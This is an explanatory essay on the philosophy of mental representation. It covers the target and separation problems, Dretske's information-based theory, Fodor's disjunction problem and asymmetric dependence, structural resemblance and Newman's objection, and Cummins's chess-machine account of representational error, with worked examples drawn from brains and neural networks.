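# The target and separation problems: what makes an internal state about something, and what reads it

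## What is it for a state in a brain or network to be about something?

A representation is about something. A photograph of a tree is about the tree, and a thought about yesterday's party is about the party. Philosophers call this property *intentionality*, a technical term unrelated to doing things on purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation*, the view that thoughts and perceptions are about things because the mind contains representations goes back at least to Aristotle. Cognitive science still explains mental processes in terms of representations.

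A whole person can represent something, as when she thinks of a party, but so can a part of her. *The Many Problems of Representation*, a survey of the field, gives the example of an auditory system that represents a tiny time difference between sounds without the listener knowing about it. States of this second kind raise most of the philosophical problems, because nobody can report what they are about. The same is true of the internal states of an artificial neural network.

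### A map and a walker

A woman uses a paper map to find the station in an unfamiliar town. The paper and ink are the *vehicle*, the physical thing that represents. The *content* is how the map shows things to be, for instance that the station is north of the bridge. It determines what the town would have to be like for the map to be accurate. The *target* is what the map should represent on this occasion, whether or not it does so correctly. Here, the target is the town she is in. The woman is the reader. As *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* observes, a map represents terrain for an agent who can read it and use it to guide behaviour.

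The same target can be represented with different contents. In an example from *The Many Problems of Representation*, someone thinks of the same party as "yesterday's party" and as "my last birthday party". If she thinks it took place a week ago, her thought is false because the party it is about took place yesterday. A state can also have content without a target. For example, someone can imagine a horse without having in mind any actual horse against which the image could be checked.

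*Misrepresentation* occurs when a state represents its target as being a way that it is not. If the town has moved its station since the surveyors came, the map misrepresents the town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a man who sees a crumpled newspaper, blown along by the wind, as a cat slinking down the street. The vehicle is presumably some state of his nervous system, the target is the newspaper, and the content concerns a cat. The state is mistaken only because its target is a newspaper, since representing a cat is not in itself an error. This technical sense of "target" comes from the philosopher Robert Cummins, whose *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996) bases a theory of error on the difference between target and content.

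A walker could use the same map in two towns built to the same plan, so nothing printed on the map determines which town is its target. Similarly, Godfrey-Smith (2005), in *Folk Psychology as a Model*, points out that a scientific model doesn't itself specify which real system it is for. Two biologists could apply one mathematical model of natural selection to two different species, and a third could study its equations with no species in mind. The scientist chooses the target and separately decides in which respects the model should resemble it.

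A representation, like a map, has a maker and a reader. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls the mechanism that makes it the *producer* and the mechanism whose operation depends on it the *consumer*. David Papineau, in *Teleosemantics* (2016), applies these terms to monkey alarm calls, where the caller is the producer and the responder is the consumer. A consumer doesn't need to understand anything. Within a single animal, it may be a circuit that starts the legs moving when another circuit fires.

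The map helps the walker because its layout matches the town's. This match is a *structural correspondence*, a mapping under which relations among the parts of the representation match relations among the things represented. Suppose three dots on the map stand for a church, a bridge and a station, and *f* maps each dot to its place. The correspondence holds if, for any two dots *a* and *b*, *a* lies to the right of *b* exactly when *f*(*a*) lies east of *f*(*b*). Mathematicians call a one-to-one mapping that preserves every chosen relation in this way an *isomorphism*.

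Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, notes that we can't say whether a sheet of paper is isomorphic to Chicago until someone chooses which marks on the paper, which things in Chicago, and which relations among them count. The ink might correspond to the streets or to the elevations. A walker using a map makes these choices without noticing, because she has learned that blue means water and that north is at the top.

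### The map without the walker

A map could also be inside an animal's head. A pattern of activity in its brain might correspond to the layout of the ground around its nest, and the animal might use this pattern to help it find its way home without anyone looking at the pattern.

According to *The Many Problems of Representation*, a photograph shows a party because people look at it and see the party there. The photograph has only *derived* intentionality, which comes from its viewers. Nerve activity has no such viewers, and a small reader inside the head would only raise the same question about the reader's own states. People can give an artificial network's outputs a meaning, as readers do with print. But that leaves open whether a state in the middle of the network, which no user ever sees, represents anything for the network's own workings.

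The internal states of an artificial network consist of numbers computed by simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a stored number called a *weight*, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule, such as replacing any negative total with zero. The result is the unit's *activation*. For example, a unit that receives 1 and 2 through weights of 0.5 and 0.2 gets a total of 0.9, which it passes on. With weights of 0.5 and −0.4, the total would be −0.3, and the unit would pass on zero.

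Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed while the network is in use, while the activations change with every input. The activations in a layer of a thousand units form a *vector*, a list of a thousand numbers that one can picture as a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Units between the input and the output are called *hidden units*. A language model is a network trained to predict text. In the usual kind, each word or word fragment of the input has its own vector of activations at each layer.

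*Use and usability* (2026), which compares how several sciences use the word "representation", adopts "internal state" as a neutral term for anything researchers measure inside a system that may or may not represent something. Its typical examples are the activations of hidden units and the activity of voxels, the small blocks into which an fMRI scanner divides the brain. The neutral term is useful because a vector of activations is only a candidate vehicle of representation until someone shows that it represents something. *The Many Problems of Representation* argues that weights can represent too, at least on theories that tie representation to what learning brought about. Learning may shape the weights to match some lasting statistical pattern in the world, and the weights can misrepresent that pattern.

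### Two problems

The walker did two jobs that now need explaining without her. She settled which town the map was for, and she read it.

The *target problem* is the question of what makes an internal state about one domain rather than another. It is difficult because any state carries information about many things. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a navigator's map, which also carries information about the ink the factory had in stock and the conventions of modern mapmaking. The paper argues that the map does not represent these facts for the navigator because it plays no causal part in any behaviour of hers that concerns them. This condition rules out the ink, but it works less well when one piece of behaviour concerns several things at once.

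The *separation problem* is the question of what distinguishes a representation from the mechanisms that produce and use it. A paper map is obviously separate from the walker who reads it, since the walker can hand it to someone else. In a brain or network, it is far from clear where to draw the line. In a brain, the firing that represents something and the circuit that responds to it are both nerve cells at work, and one cell may belong to both. In a network, the activations of one layer are the input to the next, which responds with more activations.

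Descriptions of working systems often assume answers to both problems. *Situated Neural Representations*, for example, describes an internal state that tracks a target and guides behaviour with respect to it. Applying that description to a real brain requires knowing what makes a particular thing the target and which part of the system the state guides.

Solving one problem does not necessarily solve the other. Suppose an insect has a neuron that fires faster the longer the insect walks away from its nest, and a motor circuit that turns the insect around once the firing passes a threshold. An anatomist can trace the connection and find that the motor circuit reads the neuron. But on level ground, the firing rate rises with the distance from the nest, the number of steps taken and the energy spent. The motor circuit would behave the same way whichever of these the neuron was about, so identifying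 the circuit does not show which one it is.

For the opposite case, suppose engineers train a network on routes through a single town until it gives the correct next turn from any street corner. Suppose also that this training makes the town the target. An investigator might still find no map inside the network. The connections that store the layout might be the same ones that work out the turn, so nobody could alter the stored layout without altering how the network works out the turn.

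The target and separation problems are different questions, but a theory can make the answer to one depend on the answer to the other. On Millikan's account, what an internal structure ought to correspond to depends on how its user would employ it if everything worked as evolution or learning designed it to. Anyone who accepts this has to identify the user before asking about the target, and if the representation and its user are not separate, the account can't be applied.

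### What an answer may not assume

Most philosophers of mind would reject the answer that the state is about the town because the animal, or the network, *means* the town by it. They suppose, or at least hope, that facts about the mind can be explained in the terms of natural science, a position known as *naturalism*. Godfrey-Smith's *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* (2006) describes the aim as showing how the internal states of a wholly physical agent could represent the world as a matter of objective fact. In practice, a naturalist definition of representation can't use words like "means", "refers", "true", "believes", "desires" or "intends".

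One motive for the ban is the belief that only physical things and relations are real. Cummins supports the ban for methodological reasons instead. "Represents" belongs to the same family of words as "means" and "refers", and defining one of them by another is circular. He does not rely on physicalism because he feels awkward about demanding a physical account of representation alone. He admits that he cannot do without numbers, sets and propositions, and has no idea how a strict physicalist should account for them.

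On almost every account, thinking requires representing something, so defining representation in terms of what someone believes or intends is circular. Cognitive scientists also try to explain thought in terms of representation, and their explanation fails if representation depends on thought. Cummins warns against the circle of explaining belief by rationality, rationality by representation, and representation by belief.

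The ban also applies to the definition of "target", because a target is what a state *should* represent, and "should" normally implies someone with a purpose. A naturalistic theory has to replace that purpose with something else, and many philosophers use biological function, as when we say a heart should pump blood. Cummins writes that a use of a representation "intends" its target, but he marks "intends" as a technical term and explains it by the function of the mechanism that makes the representation.

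Some philosophers decline to say what makes an internal state about something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if an observer can successfully predict its behaviour by treating it as rational, and that there is nothing more to having them. Cummins objects that defining representation in terms of rationality undermines the use of representation to explain rational thought. This is a good objection, but it has little force against someone willing to give up that explanation.

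In 1983, Stephen Stich proposed that psychology should stop classifying states by their content. He argued that a state's effects depend on its intrinsic structure, while its content depends on outside factors such as its history and surroundings, so content has no place in a causal explanation. He later changed his mind on several of these points. *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* quotes a reply on behalf of neuroscience that even where researchers can identify the causes of behaviour in purely neural terms, they need the activity to be about things in the environment to understand why it produces this behaviour. For example, the shapes of the ink marks and the state of the walker's brain may be enough to explain each turn she takes, but whether the turns bring her to the station, and would do so again from another street, depends on how the map fits the town.

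If that is right, a naturalistic theory has something to explain. According to Godfrey-Smith's 2006 paper, the most popular starting point is physical correlation, in a sense related to the one used in information theory. Theories based on biological function followed in the mid-1980s.

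## Do correlation and resemblance settle what a state is about?

The simplest answer to the target problem is that a state is about whatever it correlates with. Researchers seem to rely on this answer when they name cells after what activates them. Cummins (1989), in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, gives the example of a structure in a frog's brain that fires when something moves in front of the frog. It seems natural to call the structure a motion detector, and to suppose that this pattern of firing is all that makes it one. Another simple answer is that a state is about whatever it resembles, as a portrait resembles its sitter. Both answers avoid terms such as "meaning" and "intention", as naturalists require.

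### What a signal carries

The philosopher Fred Dretske worked out the correlational answer in detail. His book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) starts from the mathematical theory of communication, which measures how much information passes along a channel on average. Dretske wanted to know which information a single signal carries. His definition, as Dretske (1983) restates it in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, comes to this:

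> A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if the probability that *s* is *F* is 1 given *r* and less than 1 without *r*.

Both probabilities take into account what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge, for example, carries the information that some fuel is left only if its reading makes that certain.

The probability has to come from a lawful dependence, not a coincidence. A thermometer carries information about the temperature of the room it hangs in. If the room next door happens to be equally warm, the thermometer carries no information about that room, because it would give the same reading if that room were colder.

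Dretske has three reasons for insisting on a probability of exactly 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a thing is *F* (probability 0.91) and that it is *G* (also 0.91) without carrying the information that it is both, since the probability of both could be as low as 0.82. Information would also be lost in copying. If a message makes a second event 0.91 probable, and that event makes a third 0.91 probable, the message may make the third only about 0.83 probable. Finally, Dretske wants information to be enough for knowledge, but someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red.

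The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's work, thinks it is a mistake to require a probability of 1. One worry is that nothing in nature reaches that, since the spring in a gauge could always break. Dretske answers that anyone who computes such a probability holds some conditions fixed, including that the spring is sound. He admits that the choice of these conditions is partly pragmatic. This is awkward for a naturalist, because if the choice depends on an observer's interests, so does the information in the signal.

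Information in Dretske's sense is always true, so a gauge cannot carry the information that an empty tank has fuel in it. Because beliefs can be false, he also appealed to learning to explain them. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals and corrects her until some structure in her head responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the structure misrepresents the aeroplane as a bird, because it developed to carry information about birds.

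The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked what would have happened if the misleading thing had appeared during training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates his objection with a trained pupil who mistakes a fox for a dog. In the child's case, an aeroplane seen during training would presumably have set off the same structure. So perhaps she learned to detect things that are either birds or aeroplanes, and made no mistake. Saying that the teacher meant her to learn only about birds doesn't help, because the theory can't appeal to what anyone means. Cummins adds that animals seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it, so there may be no training period in which the probability reaches 1.

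### Horses, and cows in the dark

Fodor's objection also applies to a looser definition than Dretske's, on which a state is about whatever it correlates with best. Suppose an animal meets 100 horses and 100 cows, one at a time, at night. A state in its brain fires for all the horses and for 20 of the cows, perhaps the ones far away. We would like to say that the state represents horses and that the 20 firings for cows are errors.

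The usual measure of correlation here is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability *p* is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*),

measured in bits. Before anyone looks at the state, the question "Is it a horse?" has an uncertainty of H(0.5), which is 1 bit. The state fires on 120 of the 200 occasions, and on 100 of those 120 the animal is a horse. A firing therefore leaves an uncertainty of H(100/120), or about 0.65 bits. When the state stays silent, the animal is certainly a cow and no uncertainty remains. The average uncertainty left over is 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.39 bits, so the state carries 1 − 0.39 = 0.61 bits about whether the animal is a horse.

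The answer to "Is it a horse or one of those 20 cows?" is "yes" for 120 of the 200 animals, so the initial uncertainty is H(0.6), or about 0.97 bits. The state fires for exactly these animals, so it removes all the uncertainty and carries 0.97 bits about this question.

If the best correlate is the target, the state is about horses and those 20 cows, and all 120 firings are correct. Any state correlates perfectly with the group of all the things that set it off, so on this view no state could ever be in error.

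Dretske's definition has the same result. A firing makes it only 0.83 probable that a horse is present, so the state never carries the information that there is a horse, even when there is one. It does carry the information that there is a horse or one of those cows. Lowering the required probability to 0.8 would allow the state to carry the information that there is a horse, but it would still carry the information that there is a horse or one of those cows.

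Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*, made this difficulty famous as the *disjunction problem* (a disjunction is an "or" statement). The problem remains even if no brain would use an artificial category like "horse or one of those 20 cows", because "animal that looks like a horse from here" is an ordinary category and fits the firings just as well. Researchers who train a probe on a network's activations face a similar choice, since they decide which category the probe should predict.

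One remedy is to count only what sets the state off under good conditions, such as in daylight and at close range, when perhaps only horses would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two difficulties that Fodor found with this. First, the remedy has to explain why the state means "horse" and not "horse in good light". Second, even if the state does mean "horse" in good light, we need a reason to think that it still means this in the dark, when cows set it off too. The conditions also have to exclude every source of error without mentioning error, and Cummins doubts that anyone can describe them in naturalistic terms.

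Something other than a dog can cause a thought about dogs without any error. The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" may make someone think of dogs, but she hasn't mistaken the question for a dog. A theory has to keep such questions out of the content of her thought, and a remedy designed for errors, such as mistaking a fox for a dog in bad light, may not do so. *Robustness without asymmetry* argues that "the disjunction problem" is a label for several related problems, which may need different solutions.

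### How far out is the target?

When the animal sees a horse, light from the horse forms an image on the animal's retina, and the retina sends signals to the brain. The state correlates with the horse, the light, the image and the signals. The *distality problem* is to explain why the state is about the horse and not about something closer to the state in this chain.

On Dretske's definition, a sound can carry both the information that the doorbell is ringing and the information that someone is pressing the button. He is happy with this result because he thinks a signal normally carries many pieces of information at once. It is more of a problem for a theory of what a state is about, because the definition doesn't determine which of the two the sound is about.

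Choosing the best correlate is worse still, since it favours the near end of the chain. If the animal outside can affect the state only by way of the retina, then

I(animal; state) ≤ I(retina; state),

where I stands for mutual information. This is the *data-processing inequality* of information theory. The state can't recover anything about the animal that the retina has lost. Suppose that the 20 distant cows cast the same outline on the retina as a horse does, and that the state fires whenever this outline appears. Then it carries 0.97 bits about the outline and only 0.61 about horses. And since nothing correlates with a state better than the state itself, the rule ends by making every state about itself.

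Dretske later proposed a way out, which Cummins discusses. Certain bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down towards the oxygen-free water they need. Dretske imagines giving such a creature a temperature sensor too, so that either device can make it change course. The internal state that controls its direction still correlates with the direction of oxygen-free water, but not with the magnet or the temperature alone. If the creature can learn new cues, the list of cues will keep changing while the water stays the same, which counts against saying that the state is about "magnet or temperature".

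Cummins grants that this is progress, because it gives us a reason to look beyond the sensory input when several changing routes lead to the same state. But at any one moment, a complete description of the creature's sensory input still correlates with the state at least as well as the water does. Having more routes also doesn't help with cows that look like horses, since the horse and the cow are equally far from the creature's senses.

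### Errors that depend on successes

Fodor's own solution, which he first published in 1987, does not look for the best correlate. He noticed that mistakes seem to depend on correct uses, while correct uses don't depend on mistakes. Cows set the state off only because horses do. If the animal learned to tell cows from horses, the cows would stop setting it off and the horses would carry on. He called this relation *asymmetric dependence*. On the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state means "horse" if:

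1. It is a law that horses cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes the state does so only because horses do, and horses do not cause it only because the other thing does.
3. The dependence holds at a single time, whichever link came first.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dog. A bell makes the dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but we don't want to conclude that salivating means "food".

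The main objection concerns the words "only because". *Covariance II*, a chapter of Cummins's book, presses it with shrews that look like mice, and the argument works equally well for our animals. Horses produce a certain look, the look causes the state, and cows at night set the state off by producing the same look. We can break these links in three places:

- If the look stops causing the state, neither horses nor cows set it off.
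- If cows stop producing the look, horses still set the state off.
- If horses stop producing the look, perhaps because a disease disfigures them, cows still set the state off.

Fodor needs it to be true both that cows would stop causing the state if horses did, and that horses would still cause it if cows stopped. No single way of imagining the change gives him both results. If we break the link between the look and the state, he gets the first but not the second. If we instead change the appearance of the animals that stop causing the state, he gets the second but not the first.

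Fodor could stipulate which break to imagine in each case. Cummins admits that he has no conclusive argument against this, but he thinks it leaves a formula that gives the right answers without explaining them. If the obvious reason for choosing these two breaks is that the state is about horses, the theory assumes what it was supposed to explain. Several critics have made the related complaint that a pattern of brain activity could have many independent causes, and it would be surprising if cows could produce it only because horses can. The easiest explanation for that dependence is that the pattern already means "horse" and the animal mistakes the cow for one.

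Fodor might answer that he has only offered sufficient conditions, and that a case that meets them would be enough to show how meaning could be natural. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that he can't confine himself to hypothetical cases and has to ask whether the laws governing actual thinkers depend on one another in the way he describes.

The theory also has trouble with distality. If horses caused the state through a single pattern on the retina, the link from horses to the state would depend on the link from the pattern. But if horses came to look different, the pattern could still cause the state, so its link would not depend on horses. By Fodor's test, the state would mean the pattern. In reality, horses cause the state through many patterns, and breaking the link from any one of them leaves the others working. There may then be no link basic enough for the test to assign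 the state a meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is still no agreed way to separate the causes that fix content from the rest without relying on facts about meaning.

### Matching structures

Causal theories became popular partly because resemblance had seemed to fail. According to Cummins, Berkeley and Hume favoured the view that ideas are images that share properties with what they represent, so the idea of a red ball is itself red and round. But nobody expects to find a red, round patch in the brain of someone looking at one. More recent theories look for a resemblance in structure, like the one between a map and a town.

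Take a set *A* of internal states with a relation *R* among them, and a set *B* of external things with a relation *S*. A *homomorphism* is a function *f* that assigns a member of *B* to each member of *A* in such a way that, for every *x* and *y* in *A*,

if *R*(*x*, *y*), then *S*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)).

An isomorphism, such as the one between the map and the town, is stricter. It is also one to one with nothing left over, and *S*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) holds only if *R*(*x*, *y*) does. Johnson (2002), in *Structural Semantics*, defends the view that a mental state represents an external state of affairs if and only if there is a homomorphism from the first to the second. Much of her dissertation deals with what she calls the *uniqueness problem*, which is that a structure that maps onto one thing in this way will always map onto others as well.

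Small numbers are enough to show this. Suppose that a cell fires at a low, a medium or a high rate, and that an object can be at any of ten distances, from 1 to 10 metres. A mapping from rates to distances preserves order if a higher rate always goes with a greater distance. We can choose any three of the ten distances, and there is just one way to assign each choice in order. The number of mappings is therefore

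(10 × 9 × 8) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 120.

On one of these mappings, the three rates stand for 1, 2 and 3 metres, and on another they stand for 8, 9 and 10. The order of the rates doesn't determine whether the medium rate means 2 metres or 9.

More structure narrows the choice of mappings. If the medium rate is exactly midway between the other two, and the mapping has to preserve this as well, the three distances must be evenly spaced. Steps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres allow 8, 6, 4 and 2 mappings, which leaves 20 of the 120. If the cell had ten rates instead of three, only one mapping onto the ten distances would preserve their order. But the ten rates would map just as well onto ten temperatures, or onto the ages of ten trees. So the extra structure can't establish that the target is distance, though it does determine which rate goes with which distance once we know that it is.

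If we have already decided which relations count, we can reasonably hope that a complicated enough structure, such as the street plan of a large city, would fit only one thing in the world.

### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman showed how much depends on that decision in his reply to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world that causes our perceptions. On this view, we know that physical things stand in relations with a certain structure, but not what the relations are. Newman (1928) objected in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that this amounts to almost no knowledge, because any collection with enough members has relations with the required structure.

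Take the three firing rates again, and pair them with a teapot, the Moon and Paris. In set theory, a relation is just a set of ordered pairs. Let *S* be the set containing (teapot, Moon), (Moon, Paris) and (teapot, Paris). Then *S* orders the three objects exactly as "lower than" orders the three rates, and the pairing is an isomorphism. The recipe is quite general. Given any one-to-one pairing *f* of the members of *A* with the members of *B*, define

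*S* = {(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) : *R*(*x*, *y*)}.

This *S* matches *R* by construction. If all we know is that some relation among external things has the structure of *R*, we know only that there are enough things.

We found 120 mappings even with the relation fixed as "nearer than". Newman let the relation vary too, so a city's street plan matches any large enough collection of objects. Readers have generally thought that Russell conceded the point in his letter to Newman of 24 April 1928, but Landini (2017) argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that a crucial "not" is missing from the text.

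### Which way does representation run?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that resemblance is symmetric but representation is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the arguments that turned philosophers against resemblance. If a map is isomorphic to a town, the town is also isomorphic to the map, because the pairing can be reversed, but the town doesn't represent the map. Two copies of the map match each other better than either matches the town, but neither copy represents the other.

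Johnson's version technically avoids this objection because a homomorphism need not run both ways. Three firing rates map into ten distances in order, but ten distances can't map into three rates in order, since some of them would have to share a rate. The direction here, though, depends only on the sizes of the two sets. If the cell had ten rates and the object could be at only three distances, the distances would map into the rates but not the reverse, so by the same test the distances would represent the cell. A theorist can avoid this result by applying the test only to mental states, but then she is using something other than resemblance to decide which side is the representation.

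### What could be added to resemblance?

One reply to Newman is to count only natural relations, such as being nearer, hotter or older, or only relations that play a causal role. This seems fair, since nobody thinks a brain is sensitive to every set of ordered pairs, and it excludes the set made from the teapot, the Moon and Paris. But anyone who gives this reply accepts that structure doesn't decide which relations count. Distance, temperature and age all still qualify, so the target remains open wherever two natural relations share a structure. The reply also doesn't answer Goodman's objection, because a match between natural relations is as symmetric as any other.

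A causal link can determine what a state is about when resemblance cannot. The philosopher Dennis Stampe asked what makes a photograph a picture of Judy and not of her identical twin, Trudy. It resembles both equally, but only Judy stood in front of the camera. Collins (2009), in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, builds a theory in which causal history determines which thing a state refers to, and structure determines how the state represents that thing. Causation also runs in one direction, which answers Goodman's objection. The theory allows a state to be wrong, since its cause may not have the structure that the state represents it as having.

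This concedes that the cause fixes the target, rather than resemblance, so the distality problem returns. Judy helped to cause the photograph, but so did the light and the lens, and a causal account has to specify which of these the photograph is of. Newman's argument may return as well. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that it challenges every causal theory of perception, not only Russell's.

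The other possible addition is use. When two towns have the same plan, a walker's map is about the town where she is using it, even if the surveyor drew it in the other one. On this view, whatever uses the representation determines its target, so the target can change while the map and its history stay the same. It could not change in this way if a causal link to the surveyor's town determined it. In an animal's head, the user is another mechanism, and its use has to be explained without intentions, perhaps by what selection or learning shaped the mechanism to do. Resemblance still matters, because once the walker's use has made this town the target, the map's accuracy depends on how well it matches the streets.

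## How does what a state is aimed at differ from what it says?

Cummins built his 1996 theory on the idea that a representation's target and its content depend on different facts, as they do for the walker's map. He starts with a theory of error and works back to representation. Other theorists first said what a state represents and then tried to explain error, which led them into the disjunction problem.

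### The chess machine

Cummins's main example is a program that plays chess. It stores a position as a matrix, an eight-by-eight table with an entry for each square. The entry names the piece on the square, or is 0 if the square is empty. In the position Cummins calls P1, the program is playing White and has a king, a bishop and a knight against Black's lone king. Black's king is in row 1, column 7. White's king is in row 3, column 7, its bishop is in row 2, column 6, and its knight is in row 3, column 5.

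A routine that looks ahead now works through some possible moves:

1. Black's king moves into the corner, to row 1, column 8. White's pieces cover every square next to it. If they still do so after White's next move, and Black is not in check, Black will have no legal move. This is stalemate, and the game is a draw.
2. To prevent stalemate, the routine tries moving White's king to row 4, column 6, which gives Black's king a way out.
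3. Black's king takes it and moves to row 2, column 8. Cummins calls this series of three moves M, and the position it leads to P2.
4. The routine needs a matrix of P2 to judge the result. Suppose that it builds a matrix of some other position, P3, and that P3 is a stalemate.
5. The routine concludes that M leads to stalemate, and rejects a good move.

The target of the matrix is P2, because the computation needs a representation of P2 at that point. Its content is P3, the position it represents. The error is the mismatch between target and content. The matrix represents P3 perfectly, and the program could use it without error if a different series of moves led to P3.

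P2 is not on the board and may never be, so it can't have caused the matrix. A theory that identifies the target with the cause would need another way to handle hypothetical positions, which are almost all that looking ahead involves.

### Why error needs two independent facts

If the content of a representation determined its target, a matrix that represents P3 would be aimed at P3 and would be correct. If the target determined the content, a matrix aimed at P2 would represent P2 and would also be correct. In both cases the program would have made no representational error, so such an error couldn't explain its bad decision. Cummins concludes that error is possible only if target and content can vary independently.

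A representation can be true and still be an error in this sense. Cummins imagines a student who has learned that people recognise letters more easily in words than alone. That is true, but people also recognise letters more easily in pronounceable strings that aren't words. An exam asks which statement best describes the effect, and the student, who remembers only the narrower one, chooses it. Her answer is true but still an error, because her target was the best description on the list. A false representation can also be correct. Someone who begins a proof by supposing the opposite of what she hopes to prove needs to represent something false, so representing a truth instead would be a mistake.

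*Conceptual Flux* draws the opposite lesson from the difficulty of explaining error, arguing that no naturalistic theory of content is consistent with misrepresentation. It claims that when we say we have found an error, we have really given up one concept and adopted another. On this view, a programmer who repaired the chess machine would have changed what its matrices mean. The view is consistent, but it gives up the ordinary explanation that the unrepaired machine threw away a win because it had the position wrong.

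### Intenders

Cummins uses an *intender*, rather than the matrix, to explain what determines the target. An intender is a mechanism whose function is to represent a certain thing. For example, an animal's visual system might have the function of representing the layout of the animal's surroundings. When it builds a representation, the target is the actual layout at that moment. The mechanism's function and the state of the world together determine the target.

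The clearest case is a variable in a program, which is a named place for storing a value. "We name variables after targets," as Cummins puts it. A chess program might have a variable called CURRENT_POSITION. One routine stores a matrix there, and other routines read it to get the positions of the pieces. The programmer wrote those routines on the assumption that whatever is stored there is the current position. If the variable contains a matrix of P3 while the pieces on the board are in P1, the program will choose its move for the wrong position.

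The same matrix would have a different target if the program stored it in another variable, POSITION_AFTER_M. So a target belongs to a particular use of a representation, and the same matrix can be an error in one use but not in another. Cummins applies this to Pavlov's dog, in which the sound of a bell produces a representation of food. This is not an error if the mechanism that produces the representation has the function of representing what to expect next, but it would be if the function were to represent the sound the dog is hearing.

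A representation can't determine its own target either. When someone reads the sentence "My target is the Eiffel Tower", her language system builds a representation whose target is the sentence's meaning, not the tower, because the system's function is to represent what sentences mean.

When the program stores the matrix of P3 in POSITION_AFTER_M, it believes, in Cummins's terms, that the position after M is P3. The matrix represents only an arrangement of pieces, and the rest of the belief's content comes from where the program stores the matrix. Cummins calls the use of a representation for a target an *application*, and he holds that beliefs get their content from applications. An investigator who searched the program for a representation of the belief's whole content would not find one, but she would be wrong to conclude that the program lacked the belief.

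For the same reason, two beliefs can have the same content but different targets. One mechanism might have the function of representing what is in a basket, and another of representing where the cat is. Either could produce the belief that the cat is in the basket, but the first needs a representation of the cat to do so, and the second needs a representation of the basket. Even an excellent representation of the cat would be an error in the second mechanism.

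Cummins defines the target as what the system "expects to find" when it looks the representation up. This expectation is an assumption built into the system's design, since treating it as a belief would make the definition circular. He rejects the natural alternative, which defines the target as whatever the program needs to represent in order to succeed, because success depends on too many other things. The program might misrepresent a position, reject a move as a result, and do well because the move was bad for some other reason. Or its position might be so poor that no representation would help.

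### Can a state have content before anything uses it?

Cummins's account of content is structural. According to Millikan, he holds that a representation equally represents everything to which it is isomorphic. A map's content therefore doesn't depend on whether anyone reads it. Having many matches is less of a problem here than it was for resemblance as a theory of the target, because the intender is supposed to pick out one thing, and the only question is whether the representation matches it.

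Most of his case consists of objections to the rival view that content comes from use. One version of that view identifies a state's content with its role in the system's reasoning. The next two chapters of his book, starting with *More about Error*, argue that this version makes error impossible. Suppose the only evidence for what the matrix of P3 means to the program is what the program does with it. Then we have no reason to say the program plays chess badly. We could equally say that it plays another game, which Cummins calls "schess", and that it played schess very well when it rejected the king's move.

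A better version counts only the uses that helped an animal's ancestors survive. This version avoids at least the simple form of the argument that target and content must be independent. If a state acquired its content from past encounters with horses, its target tonight could still be a cow, and using the state would then be an error. Cummins therefore needs further arguments, and he gives three.

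Useful representations may be inaccurate. A field mouse meets many more crows than hawks, but mistaking a hawk for a crow is far more serious than the reverse. A quick system that never misses a hawk but often mistakes crows for hawks may serve the mouse better than an accurate but slower one. Cummins argues that if the correct uses are the useful ones, we can no longer say that the quick system makes mistakes. A defender could reply that the system was worth having only because some of the birds were hawks, so only those uses should count.

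He also takes an argument from Fodor about things that always occur together. A frog snaps at small dark things, most of which are flies. If flies and small dark specks occur together in the frog's surroundings, selection would favour the same mechanism whether its state represented flies or specks.

Cummins's last argument is about the order of explanation, and it seems to me the most important for his structural account. A map in a rat's head helps the rat because it matches the maze. If the map's correctness consisted only in its having helped, that correctness couldn't explain why the map helped. A defender of use might say that the match explains the rat's success but counts as a representation only because of its history. Cummins answers that being a representation then adds nothing to the explanation, since the match already explains the success.

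This allows for content that a system can't yet use. *More about Error* distinguishes what a way of representing can express from what a particular system can do with it, and gives an example from Galileo, who drew time as a vertical length and velocity as a horizontal one, so that the area of the figure represented the distance travelled. A body that moves at 3 metres per second for 4 seconds travels 12 metres, and its figure is a rectangle with an area of 3 × 4 = 12. A body that speeds up steadily from rest to 6 metres per second in the same time gives a triangle with an area of ½ × 6 × 4, which is also 12. If the body speeds up unevenly, one side of the triangle becomes a curve. The area still represents the distance, but according to Cummins the standard geometry of the day had no way to compare such an area with others.

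In 2006, Cummins and several co-authors called this *unexploited content* and used it to argue against theories that derive content from the uses that selection favoured. An animal can apparently learn to get more out of a map it already has. If content came only from use, a feature of the map would gain its content when the animal learned to use it. It seems more natural to say that the animal has discovered content that was already there.

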